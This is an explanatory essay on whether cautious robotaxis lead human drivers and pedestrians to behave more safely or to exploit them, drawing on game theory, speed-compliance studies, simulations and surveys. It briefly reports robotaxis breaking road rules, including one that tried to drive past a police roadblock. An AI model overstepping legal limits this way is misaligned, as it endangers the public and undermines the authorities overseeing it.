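# Cautious AI agents among people: do they set safer norms or get exploited?

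## Cautious agents, social norms and the games people play on the road

Automated vehicles are driven by software. Some are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel and share the streets of several American cities with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Developers have tended to make automated vehicles careful. They commonly program them to yield to pedestrians unconditionally, according to *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026).

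Suppose parked cars leave room for only one vehicle on a street, and a driver reaches the gap at the same moment as an oncoming robotaxi. *Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles* (2024) points out that two oncoming cars cannot pass each other on a stretch like this, so one has to give way or the road blocks. If the other car had a human driver, the driver would slow down, try to judge what the other car was about to do, and often wait. But this driver has met robotaxis here before and knows that they stop, so the driver keeps going and the robotaxi stops.

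People disagree about how thousands of such encounters will affect the way humans drive and walk. Some expect people who spend their days around careful machines to behave more safely themselves. Others expect them to learn, as this driver has, that the machine always gives way, and to take advantage of it. Still others think caution works only if the machine sometimes refuses to give way.

It is hard to tell whether cautious cars set safer norms or get exploited, partly because different effects can look alike from the roadside. A driver stuck behind a robotaxi that keeps to the speed limit also keeps to the limit because there is no room to overtake. This is pacing. Another driver may have picked up a slower habit and keep it even on an empty road. A speed camera would record the same speed for both. Exploitation means taking a benefit from an AI partner's expected restraint that one would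 take less often, or not at all, from a person. It can happen alongside either of the other effects, so a street can have lower speeds and more pushing in at the same time.

### What makes an agent cautious

A cautious agent is an AI agent that follows the written rules, leaves wide safety margins and gives way when unsure. A robotaxi usually does all three, but in traffic it regularly has to choose between them.

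Keeping a safe distance can conflict with traffic law. heise online's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic* describes a Waymo robotaxi that drove in an oncoming lane in San Francisco for 30 seconds because several people on scooters occupied its own lane. Waymo defended the manoeuvre as a careful way to avoid the risk of someone falling. Traffic rules can also conflict with one another. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Waymo product manager Chris Ludwick told Bindley (2025) that a driver behind a stopped delivery truck must either cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, and both are against the rules. A human would go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

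Much of giving way is courtesy that no statute requires. Bindley recalls that Waymos used to wait when they reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, and reliably let in drivers who were trying to get round a left-turning vehicle. A car that keeps wide margins won't necessarily give way. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (Valiente, Toghi et al., 2022) distinguishes individual traits, such as aggressiveness or tolerance for risk, from social preferences, such as egoism and altruism, and observes that an aggressive driver is not necessarily selfish. Equally, a cautious car can be selfish, hanging well back from the vehicle ahead but still taking its turn at every junction.

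Traffic researchers' standard measures include headway, which is the time or distance between a vehicle and the one it follows. A two-second headway at 72 kilometres an hour is 40 metres. The cut-in gap is the space in front of a vehicle that another driver accepts when changing into its lane. The penetration rate is the share of vehicles on a road that are automated. At a rate of 5%, one vehicle in twenty is automated.

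Not all robotaxis drive cautiously, and those that do may not stay that way. By late 2025 Waymo was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", as Ludwick told Bindley, on the grounds that overly passive vehicles disrupt traffic. Relying on the robotaxi to stop at the narrow gap is therefore riskier for the other driver now than it was a few years ago. Some lapses in caution are not deliberate. In November 2026 California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways after a string of incidents. In one of them, Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Findings about robotaxis apply to cautious agents only to the extent that the vehicles studied drove cautiously.

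### Conventions, social norms and what it takes to set one

A convention is a regular way of acting that each person follows because the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the usual starting point, the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 analysis. For Lewis, a group's regularity is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers general conformity as long as nearly all the others conform. There must also be an alternative that people would have followed just as readily if the others had, and all of this must be common knowledge. Driving on the right is an example. Driving on the left would work as well if everyone did it, but in a country that drives on the right, anyone who drives on the left risks a head-on collision, so the convention needs little policing.

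A social norm is a shared rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines this more exactly in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*. In this account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to a given kind of situation, and prefer to conform to it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others conform, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. They must also believe that enough others expect them to conform, which is a normative expectation. Some people also need the prospect of a penalty.

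On some roads where two lanes merge into one, drivers let cars in one at a time from each side. Leaving a space for the car alongside loses a driver a few seconds, but drivers do it because everybody else seems to and because others would honk if they closed the gap. If the others stopped alternating, or stopped minding when someone didn't, drivers would no longer be willing to leave a space. This dependence on other people distinguishes a social norm from a moral rule, which a person follows out of conviction regardless of what others do.

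Norms also differ from laws, which are enforced by formal penalties, and the two can conflict. On a motorway where traffic usually exceeds the speed limit and drivers resent anyone who holds them up, a car travelling at the limit obeys the law but breaks the norm. A cautious agent will often be in this position, and some of the people around it will see it as a nuisance.

Bicchieri warns against identifying norms with recurrent behaviour. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever their neighbours did. A reasonable test of whether an agent has set a norm is whether people act differently because of it and continue to do so when it is absent. A study would have to rule out other causes, such as a new speed camera that arrived in the same month as the robotaxis. It would also have to follow people onto roads, or into periods, without the machines, since pacing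 ends as soon as the slow car turns off. Waymo's departure from the freeways in November 2026 could allow such a study, at least on stretches where its cars had been numerous enough to affect other drivers.

Passing this test would show only that drivers' habits had changed. For a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, drivers must also expect the new behaviour of one another and think badly of those who fall short. Lewis thought that conventions tend to develop this way on their own, because people reproach those who deviate once they see that others expect and want conformity. Margaret Gilbert replied that this is not guaranteed, and that people could keep up a convention without ever enforcing it.

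Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, list the imitation of role models among the ways norms spread through populations of software agents. A large fleet of robotaxis could in principle serve as role models for human drivers. If enough of them take turns at a merge, people will learn to expect it. But a robotaxi does not resent a driver who pushes in, and most drivers presumably realise this, so the disapproval would have to come from other people.

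### Three games

An agent that always behaves the same way can improve or worsen the behaviour of the people around it, and which it does depends a good deal on the kind of encounter they have with it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, represents an encounter as a table. In the tables below, the rows are one driver's options and the columns are the other's. Each cell gives the row driver's result, then the column driver's.

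The simplest of these games is the **coordination game**. *Convention for One Thought* (O'Connor, 2026) uses Lewis's version, in which each player gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. One example it gives is choosing which side of the road to drive on.

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver can do better by switching alone. If one player is a fixed-strategy agent, which acts the same way whatever others do, the other player's best response is to match it. With enough such agents, a population might switch to their convention.

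In the **prisoner's dilemma**, the two sides' interests conflict. Bicchieri's numbers for this game fit a queue for a motorway exit, where each driver can wait in line or cut in near the front.

| | Other waits | Other cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Cut in** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cutting in gives a driver a higher payoff whether the other driver waits (4 against 3) or cuts in (1 against 0). Two drivers who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. Only the order of these payoffs matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game as one in which cheating a cooperator has the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and, last, cooperating alone.

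If an agent always waits, the driver beside it can get a payoff of 4 by going first instead of 3 by waiting. Bicchieri argues that norms restrain people in such cases by changing what they want. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation likes mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, and likes being cheated least. When two people have these preferences, the dilemma becomes a coordination game, and each will wait if the other does. But when they stop expecting each other to follow the norm, she argues, they go back to playing the original game selfishly.

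The narrow gap is instead a **chicken game**, named after the dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side prefers to go first, but the worst outcome is that both go. Soni and Fox measure both delay and collisions in seconds. Suppose that going first means no delay, giving way means a 5-second delay, and a crash is as bad as losing 1,000 seconds. These numbers are losses, so lower is better.

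| | Other gives way | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |
| **Go** | 0, 5 | 1,000, 1,000 |

A thousand seconds, about 17 minutes, is a low penalty for a collision; Soni and Fox would expect people to value a real one at something like millions of seconds. A higher figure would not change the game's structure, which depends on a clash being worse than backing down. The Stanford Encyclopedia's sample payoffs for hawk-dove, another name for this game, fail that condition. They make fighting the better reply even to an opponent who fights, so they describe a prisoner's dilemma.

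In the game of chicken, a driver should go if the other will give way, and give way if the other will go. The right choice therefore depends on what each driver believes the other will do, and because a crash is so harmful, a driver should go only when almost certain that the other will give way. Engineers use the same model for junctions. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a game in which each approaching vehicle can yield or go, and the possible results are delay and collision.

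Both of the game's bad outcomes occur on real roads. Waymo (2016) described how one of its test cars stopped for sandbags near a storm drain, then edged back towards the centre of its lane at about 2 miles an hour and touched the side of a bus travelling at 15. The software had predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead of it, and the test driver also expected the bus to yield. Waymo supposed that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put.

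The table probably understates how badly mutual politeness can fail, since two cars that both wait may go on waiting. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes one such deadlock, in which two automated vehicles approach a narrowing and both stop short of the gap because each predicts that the other will hold its speed. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* recounts a similar standoff, shown in a November 2024 video. Two Waymos sat behind a delivery van while a third, coming the other way, had stopped in the middle of passing it, with a fourth stuck behind.

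People mostly avoid both outcomes by letting some visible fact decide who goes. Traffic lights do this, and so does a rule that the economist Robert Sugden proposed for hawk-dove, in which whoever already holds the disputed thing keeps it and the other backs off. At a narrow gap, the car that gets there first goes first. Such a rule is stable because a driver who ignores it risks meeting someone who is relying on it. It does not fit Lewis's definition of a convention, though, because each driver would prefer that everyone else always gave way.

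A machine that gives way no matter who arrived first removes that risk. The driver in the opening scene doesn't have to notice which car reached the gap first. The 1,000 no longer counts, so the driver is choosing only between losing 5 seconds and losing none.

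## The case that cautious machines make people behave more safely

Drivers occasionally meet a robotaxi at a narrow gap, but they more often end up behind one that is driving at the speed limit when they want to go faster. People who expect robotaxis to improve human driving tend to have this situation in mind.

Marcel Moran, who teaches urban planning at San José State University, wants drivers to use the arrival of robotaxis to reset their own habits. He made the argument in *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit*, a November 2025 opinion piece for Streetsblog SF. American drivers know they are unlikely to get a ticket unless they exceed the limit by more than 10 mph. Moran thinks they have come to treat the limit plus 10 as the speed they ought to drive: "an enforcement norm has become a behavioral norm". Anyone who keeps to the limit now annoys the drivers behind. Waymo's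 cars do keep to it, and *The New York Times* had reported that being stuck behind one is no fun. Moran objects to treating obedience to the law as a drawback. Speeding plays a part in roughly 30% of American road deaths, about as many as drunk driving.

In Bicchieri's terms, this is a social norm that conflicts with the law. Moran does not explain how sharing the road with robotaxis would change what drivers expect of one another. The robotaxis could hold other cars back, change drivers' idea of what is normal, or be easier to predict than people.

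### What slower driving would be worth

The Waymo study *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance* (Campolettano, Kusano and Victor, 2025) used sensors on the company's robotaxis to record vehicle speeds in San Francisco and Phoenix on two dry weekdays in September 2024. It covered only free-flowing traffic on surface streets, not freeways. The data contain over a million observations, including about 455,000 of human-driven vehicles. Each observation is one vehicle's average speed over one stretch of road.

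Depending on the city and the speed limit, 33–49% of human drivers were speeding. The 85th-percentile speed, which 85% of drivers do not exceed, was 3.6–7.2 mph over the limit. Waymo's earlier *Past the limit* (2023) found a similar range of 27–47%. These figures only partly support Moran. Speeding is common, but only 2–8% of drivers were more than 10 mph over the limit, so most people on these streets do not drive at the limit plus 10. However, the speeds are averages over a whole stretch, which hide short bursts of speed, and drivers may behave differently on freeways.

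The researchers then estimated what would happen if everyone drove at the speeds of Waymo's cars. They used a model by Rune Elvik, in which a change of *d* kilometres an hour in speed multiplies the rate of fatal crashes by e^(0.08*d*), so a drop of 5 km/h cuts fatal crashes by about a third. When they applied the model to the full range of speeds on each type of road, it predicted 27–43% fewer deaths and 18–30% fewer serious injuries. That would save about 82 lives a year, 75 in the Phoenix area and 7 in San Francisco.

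Most of this benefit comes from slowing the fastest drivers. On Phoenix roads with a 45 mph limit, Waymo's cars averaged 42.1 mph and human drivers 41.9 mph. The model still gives 29% fewer deaths there, because human speeds varied much more and the risk rises steeply at the highest speeds. Those roads account for more than half of the 82 lives.

The estimate of 82 lives assumes universal compliance. The study did not measure whether robotaxis bring anyone closer to it, and Campolettano and colleagues took care to keep the robotaxis' influence out of their data. They took human speeds from oncoming traffic, since a car travelling in the same direction as the robotaxi might have slowed down because of it. They also excluded stretches of oncoming traffic that contained another Waymo. They did not compare the speeds of cars behind a robotaxi with those of oncoming cars, which would have measured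 pacing directly.

Waymo also has an interest in the result. All three authors work for the company, though the paper declares no interests. Waymo's *Advancing Vision Zero* promotes the study as part of the company's contribution to ending traffic deaths. The estimate is plausible. The paper was peer reviewed, and it cites a Swedish study that used a simpler version of the same model and estimated that full compliance would prevent 20% of Sweden's road deaths. The greater risk is that readers will credit robotaxis with saving all the lives that would be saved if everyone slowed down.

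### Pacing

In November 2015 a police officer in Mountain View, California, stopped one of the Google prototypes that preceded Waymo's robotaxis. According to Fortune (2015), it was doing 24 mph and traffic was backing up behind it. Google had capped its prototypes at 25 mph so that they would feel "friendly and approachable".

On a road without overtaking, a driver has to keep to the limit if any of the cars just ahead does. Call the share of limit-keeping cars *p* and the number of cars ahead *n*. Each car ahead has a chance of 1 − *p* of being an ordinary car. If the cars come in random order, the chance that all of them are ordinary is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one of them holds the limit is

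1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Cars ahead | 1% keep to the limit | 5% keep to the limit | 20% keep to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 3% | 14% | 49% |
| **10** | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| **20** | 18% | 64% | 99% |

A small fleet can therefore slow many more cars than it contains, and the first few vehicles have the most effect. With ten cars ahead, raising the share that keep to the limit from 0% to 1% adds almost ten percentage points to a driver's chance of being stuck behind one of them, while raising it from 20% to 21% adds just over one point. But *n* includes only cars that the driver would catch up with, and at night or on a quiet street there may be none.

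Searson, Woolley and Crotty tested the idea in *An exploratory study to determine if a critical mass exists*, a traffic simulation study finished at the University of Adelaide in 2011. Some of the simulated cars had speed limiters, so in this respect they drove like cautious automated vehicles. The basic simulation had a single 12-kilometre lane, a 60 km/h limit and 500 vehicles an hour. With no limiters, traffic averaged about 64 km/h. As the share of limited cars rose, the others bunched up behind them, and at 30–40% all the traffic was moving at close to the limited cars' speeds.

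Traffic volume made a large difference. At 1,000 vehicles an hour, a share of about 20% had the same effect. At 250 an hour, a distinct group of faster cars remained even at a 40% share. Adding a second lane weakened the effect, and in light traffic on two lanes it almost disappeared. The average speed there fell only in proportion to the number of limited cars, which suggests that they slowed only themselves. Some traffic lights strengthened the effect by making faster cars queue behind a limited one, while others weakened it by cutting off the limited car's followers, who could speed up again on green.

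The drivers in this simulation could not learn anything and went back to their preferred speed as soon as the road was clear, so the entire effect on other cars was pacing. Searson and colleagues cite earlier researchers who called this influence "contagion", though that word suggests that drivers pick up a habit.

Pacing should matter most where drivers ignore the limit. Borsos, Horváth and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Potential Impacts of the Speed Compliance Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles*, filmed 80 cars on a street in Győr, Hungary, where the limit drops from 50 to 30 km/h outside a kindergarten. Drivers averaged 42 km/h in the 30 km/h stretch, about the same as on either side of it. In a simulation of the street, heavy traffic alone raised compliance in that stretch to 60%. Adding automated vehicles raised it to as much as 100%, as more drivers had to slow down. Part of that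 rise comes from counting the automated vehicles themselves as compliant, and once every vehicle is automated, there are no human drivers left.

A trial in Enköping, Sweden, was less encouraging. In 2024 about a hundred vehicles there, mostly buses and trucks, drove with limiters that capped their speed inside a mapped zone. They made up around 3% of traffic, so the formula gives a driver with ten vehicles ahead a 26% chance that at least one has a limiter. But *Successful results in trials with geofencing in Enköping* (2024), from the Swedish road research institute VTI, reports no difference in the speed of traffic as a whole. In a town centre, cars turn off and stop at junctions too often for long queues to last. Christian Howard, who led the project, said the share may need to be as high as 50%.

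An earlier simulation, described in VTI's *Speed limited by geofencing can save lives* (2024), also suggested that a fairly large share of vehicles would need speed limiters. According to Campolettano and colleagues' summary of that work, the 85th-percentile speed dropped measurably when 10% of vehicles had limiters, but it came close to the speed limit only when more than 70% did. Small fleets may therefore do least to slow the fastest drivers, and slowing those drivers would account for most of the lives that could be saved.

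Robotaxis are back on the streets where pacing is most likely to work. Waymo stopped using interstates nationwide in November 2026, after the California ban, and Hogan reports that its fleet now runs mainly on local roads and minor state highways.

### Imitation

Seeing a robotaxi might influence even a driver who never gets stuck behind one. People judge what is normal on a road largely by watching other cars. A newcomer to a city who sees most drivers doing 32 in a 25 mph zone will probably decide that 32 is acceptable and drive at that speed, which helps convince the next newcomer. Robotaxis add cars that always do 25. If they change drivers' idea of normal, those drivers will slow down even on an empty road, and other people will then see them driving slowly too. Everyone else might follow once the share of committed people or agents passes a tipping point, the level above which a whole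 group changes its convention.

Some drivers may be receptive. In a 2022 survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which Campolettano and colleagues cite, 61% of respondents thought driving 10 mph over the limit on a residential street was very or extremely dangerous, but about 35% had exceeded the limit by more than that in the previous month.

American cities have already tried something similar with human drivers. In "pace car" schemes, residents pledge to keep to the speed limit and put a sticker on their cars. *Pace Cars*, from the City of Northampton, Massachusetts, describes the participants as "rolling speed bumps", which is pacing. A traffic engineer in Asheville, North Carolina, told Mountain Xpress that the local scheme was "more of a peer pressure thing", which is closer to imitation.

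Rossy, Sun and colleagues (2012), in *Residential Speed Limit Reduction Case Studies*, describe two trials in Missouri. In one Springfield neighbourhood, average speeds on local streets fell by between 0.4 and 4 mph over a year. But the city had also cut the limit there from 30 to 25 mph and put up oversized signs, and either could explain the change. Nearby streets that kept the 30 mph limit are more informative, because slower driving there might be a habit people brought with them. Speeds on those streets fell at five of the eight measuring points and rose at the other three. Rossy and colleagues call the average drop of about 0.2 mph a spillover, but it is very small.

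Columbia introduced its measures in stages, which makes their effects easier to separate. In one neighbourhood, new signs and the lower limit came first, followed by a campaign that included a pledge. After the campaign, speeds fell by a further 0.7 mph on one street and 1.75 mph on another, though so few cars used the second street that its drop could have been chance. So even an example set by neighbours added little.

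Robotaxis may influence drivers less than neighbours do, because a driver who sees a Waymo doing 25 can conclude that Waymos drive at 25 without learning how fast people drive. Changes that look like imitation can also have another cause. In a driving simulator study, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), people spent less time following closely when more of the traffic was automated trucks, but only because they were more often behind trucks, to which they gave more room anyway.

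### Reliable expectations

Robotaxis could make streets safer by being easy to predict, even if no one copies them. In the coordination game, players make mistakes when they guess wrong about what their partner will do, and a partner that always behaves the same way is easier to predict.

A car 50 metres from a pedestrian who wants to cross will arrive in about 4.5 seconds at 25 mph and 3.2 seconds at 35. If some drivers do 25 and others 35, the pedestrian has to judge each car's speed or wait for a longer gap. If every car does 25, the pedestrian can judge by distance alone. Robotaxis' speeds vary less than human drivers' speeds. On San Francisco streets with a 25 mph limit, Campolettano and colleagues found that speeds had a standard deviation of 5.5 mph among human drivers and 2.5 mph among Waymo's cars.

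Moran, who walks and cycles in San Francisco, says that Waymos drive smoothly and stop at stop signs, and that having one nearby is "genuinely anxiety-reducing". This is one person's impression, but it is plausible that people who feel less anxious make fewer rushed decisions.

But consistency only helps people who have learned the pattern. Borsos and colleagues cite an early analysis of Californian crash reports in which another vehicle ran into the back of the automated one in 62% of cases. Many of these crashes happened because the automated vehicle did something the driver behind did not expect. A car that brakes whenever a pedestrian might cross is consistent, but it will surprise a driver who expects it to keep going, as most human drivers would. Drivers who have learned the pattern also know when they can safely push in.

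### When the road widens

The main objection to this view is that pacing, the best supported of the three mechanisms, stops as soon as the road widens or the robotaxi turns off. Waymo (2016) made the same point when it defended its slow prototypes, noting that Mountain View's larger boulevards usually had two or three lanes, so other cars could go around. A driver who speeds up again at the first opportunity has only been held back for a few minutes and has not adopted a norm. The limitation is worst on big, fast roads like Phoenix's 45 mph streets, which generally have more than one lane each way and account for most of the lives in Waymo's estimate.

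Supporters can reply that slowing drivers down is worthwhile even if it doesn't change their habits. Cities build speed bumps, for example, even though they don't teach anyone to drive slowly on the next street. This reply is fair as long as slowing traffic does no harm of its own, but drivers who resent being held up may take risks to get past.

Many people believe that delays frustrate drivers into taking more risks when overtaking, though there is little direct evidence. *Experimental and stated preference study of the factors that influence driver frustration* (Kinnear, Helman and colleagues, 2014) reports on a review of the international research for Scotland's transport agency. The reviewers found only one study directly on frustration and overtaking. In it, drivers on an American road accepted more risk when overtaking as traffic grew heavier. Heavier traffic also leaves fewer safe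 gaps, however, so frustration may not explain the result. Some simulation work supports the idea that delays make at least some drivers accept more risk. Another study that Kinnear and colleagues describe found that slow traffic raised frustration markedly, but that frustration grew little over time.

Driving simulator studies give some evidence that slow vehicles can provoke riskier driving. *The Slow And The Furious* put 112 students in slow traffic and found that it made them angry and stressed. Griffith University's *Overtaking Heavy Vehicles Preliminary Results* reports on drivers who followed trucks travelling slightly below the speed limit on a single-lane highway. They overtook more when there were fewer chances to do so safely. They also kept up a higher speed afterwards, which we would not expect if following a slow vehicle taught people to drive slowly. A robotaxi driving at the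 limit may provoke these reactions less than a truck driving below it.

Drivers reacted very differently. In 101 of the Griffith study's 165 simulated drives, nobody overtook, while one participant overtook 19 times in about ten minutes. The average speed behind a robotaxi could therefore fall even as a few drivers became more dangerous.

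## The case that cautious machines get exploited

Someone who meets a robotaxi at a crossing or a narrow gap can save time by going first and leaving it to stop, while a driver stuck behind a slow one has to wait for a safe place to overtake. People who expect exploitation think going first will become common as the public learns how cautious the machines are. They also expect drivers to pay less attention around vehicles that are good at avoiding crashes.

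The best-known version of the argument is about pedestrians. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) treats a crosswalk as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car. The article summarises *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, a paper Millard-Ball had just published in a planning journal.

### Crosswalk chicken

Millard-Ball observes that on most streets, pedestrians give way to cars even when they have the right of way. Nearly all drivers would rather stop than hit someone, but a few are drunk or looking at a phone. Pedestrians can't tell which ones, so it is safer to wait for every car, and this is partly why careful drivers get to go first.

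Automated vehicles don't drink or get distracted, and their developers program them to obey the law. Millard-Ball modelled a pedestrian meeting first a human driver and then an automated vehicle at a crossing, according to UC Santa Cruz. In the model, the pedestrian gave way to the human driver but crossed ahead of the automated vehicle.

The delays in the narrow-gap example show how this switch comes about. Waiting costs 5 seconds. Going first costs nothing if the other side stops and 1,000 seconds if it doesn't. If *q* is the chance that the other side does not stop, going first has an expected cost of 1,000*q* seconds. It pays when

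1,000*q* < 5, or *q* < 0.5%

| Other side | Chance it does not stop (*q*) | Expected cost of going | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human driver** | 2% | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| **Machine** | 0.01% | 0.1 seconds | 5 seconds |

These values of *q* are only illustrations, and the result also depends on how bad a crash would be. If a collision counts as a loss of a million seconds, which is closer to what Soni and Fox would expect, going first is worthwhile only if *q* is below 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. The machine in the table is not reliable enough to meet that threshold, and going first would mean an expected loss of 100 seconds. The argument therefore works best for slow encounters between cars, where a mistake might mean a dented door, and less well for pedestrians, who would have to be almost certain that the car will stop.

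Pedestrians can get round this by stepping off the kerb while the car is still far enough away to stop, seeing whether it slows, and stepping back if it doesn't. Millard-Ball thinks a step into the street may be enough to make the car yield, which gives pedestrians a reason to act unpredictably. Human drivers can discourage the tactic by not slowing down, but automated vehicles can't. TransportXtra quotes the paper's description of them as "fundamentally unable to win the game of chicken".

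Manufacturers also had a financial reason to keep their vehicles cautious. Maclean's notes that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their cars, and a collision with a pedestrian would be especially costly. Cyclists could also benefit from this caution by riding in the middle of a lane without worrying about the car behind. Millard-Ball adds that automated vehicles might cut in front of one another, because the other vehicle will always brake.

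Some of the behavior the model predicts is hard to object to. A pedestrian who waits for human drivers at a marked crosswalk but walks out in front of robotaxis is exploiting the robotaxis' caution. If the pedestrian has the right of way, though, the law already allows this. The objection is stronger when someone crosses in the middle of a block, or when a driver takes a gap that the robotaxi reached first.

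### City centres full of cautious cars

Millard-Ball imagines a 2050 in which most vehicles are automated. Pedestrians cross wherever they like, gridlocking Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, and children play basketball on residential streets. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that passengers would see every street as full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children".

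Scientific American reports that Millard-Ball outlines three possible futures for cities. In the one he calls pedestrian supremacy, people get around the centre mainly on foot. Planners could encourage this by moving drop-off points to the edges of commercial districts and making streets more pleasant to walk on. Cities could instead keep traffic from slowing down by removing crosswalks, fencing off pavements and penalising jaywalkers more often.

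The remaining possibility is that people keep driving themselves. As Boing Boing's *Game theory* (2017) relates it, being free to answer email or watch Netflix would not make up for the longer journey, so travellers would keep the advantage that human drivers have at crosswalks. Exploitation would then limit the number of cautious vehicles on the road, and with fewer of them to imitate, they would be less likely to set an example.

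These predictions apply to cities where most vehicles are automated. A pedestrian who steps in front of a robotaxi today may still have to cross another lane, where the next car probably has a human driver. While robotaxis are rare, exploitation should appear first in encounters between a robotaxi and one other road user, such as when it meets a human-driven car at a narrow gap.

Millard-Ball sees slower traffic as partly a benefit, since it could shift trips to walking and cycling. A car that stops for everyone delays its passengers, but it also makes the street easier to cross for people who currently have to wait or take a detour. Whether a city is worse off overall depends on how many people are on foot and how far the traffic backs up. The game can't settle that because it includes only one pedestrian and one car.

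### Combative drivers

Carmakers worried about drivers too. Volvo planned to put 100 self-driving cars on British roads by 2018 and leave them unmarked, according to Marketplace's *Volvo is leaving its driverless cars unmarked to avoid bullying* (2016). Erik Coelingh, a senior technical leader at Volvo, was "pretty sure" people would challenge marked cars by braking hard in front of them or getting in their way, according to International Business Times' *Autonomous Volvos will look like normal cars to prevent bullying*.

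Braking hard in front of a car to see how it reacts doesn't get a driver anywhere sooner, so it is closer to harassment than to exploitation. Coelingh was also guessing. Highways Magazine quotes him as saying it would be scientifically interesting to mark some of the cars and see whether people treated them differently, but Volvo intended to leave them all unmarked, which would have ruled out the comparison.

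That same year, the London School of Economics (LSE) and the tyre maker Goodyear studied how European drivers felt about sharing the road with automated vehicles. LSE announced the project in August under the headline *Will self-driving cars be bullied?* (2016). By the time the results came out, newspapers were answering yes, as in The Irish Times' headline *Aggressive drivers see autonomous cars as easy prey*.

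For *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Tennant, Howard and colleagues surveyed 11,827 drivers online in 11 countries and held six focus groups with 48 people in total. The talk of bullying came from the focus groups, so the evidence for it is thinner than the headline suggests. One British participant said of automated vehicles that "you're going to mug them right off", because they would stop and you could "nip round". Others expected drivers to treat well-behaved cars well in return, and one thought that people's own driving might evolve, as supporters of the safer-norms view hope.

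The researchers used 12 survey questions to place drivers on a scale from "co-operative" to "combative". One question asked how often they forced their way in when two queues of traffic merged. In the more combative half, 42% did so at least sometimes, while 90% of the more co-operative half did so only occasionally or never. The combative drivers tended to be more open to automated vehicles. Tennant and colleagues suggested that they "perhaps" saw the machines as easier to deal with than people, but this was an interpretation. The survey did not show that combative drivers were more open to automated vehicles because they planned to take advantage of them.

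A later peer-reviewed analysis of the same survey suggests the pattern is weaker. In *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles*, Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019) report a correlation of only −0.20 between how sociable drivers were and how favourably they saw automated vehicles, where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship. After allowing for other differences, such as optimism about technology, the researchers found no clear link in the Czech Republic, Italy or Serbia.

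They also asked drivers to imagine a parked truck blocking one lane of a two-lane road, which is close to the narrow-gap example. When the respondent was stuck behind the truck and an automated vehicle was coming the other way, few thought it would be easier to get round because the oncoming vehicle was automated. When the automated vehicle was stuck instead, a clear majority said they would treat it like any other car, and only a small minority said they would not help it. Less sociable drivers were more likely to refuse help and to expect an easier time getting past when they were the ones stuck.

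These answers are better evidence of drivers' intentions than the focus group remarks, but weak evidence of what drivers do after years of contact with robotaxis. In 2016, few respondents had ever encountered an automated vehicle. The questionnaire said that such cars drive themselves, but not that they would give way, which the driver in the opening example learned from experience. Tennant and colleagues point out that people adapt to new technology in ways they don't foresee, so measuring cut-ins on real roads is a better test than asking drivers what they intend to do.

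### Taking less care around careful machines

Someone who steps out in front of a robotaxi does so deliberately, but people may also become less careful around machines without deciding to. Economists call this moral hazard. On the road, it means taking less care because others take more, or because the road itself has become safer. A driver might follow an automated vehicle less attentively, or glance at a phone when the only other car at a junction is a robotaxi.

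A small model with illustrative numbers shows why this need not make the roads more dangerous. Let *x* be the driver's care and *y* the other side's care, each between 0 and 1, and let the risk of an accident be (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). Taking care costs the driver effort of *x*²/2, so each further increase in care is harder than the last. If the driver gives an accident a weight of 0.8, the total cost to the driver is

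*x*²/2 + 0.8(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)

The driver does best when the effort of one more unit of care equals the expected accident harm it prevents, which gives *x* = 0.8(1 − *y*). The more careful the other side is, the less extra care achieves, so the driver takes less.

| Encounter | Other side's care (*y*) | Driver's care (*x*) | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a human driver** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
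| **With a machine** | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| **With a human driver, after the laxer habit carries over** | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

The driver takes four-fifths less care when the other party is a machine, yet the risk falls by more than two-thirds. If the driver had stayed as careful as before, the risk would have fallen to 0.06 instead of 0.09. Moral hazard offsets only a small part of the safety gain in this example.

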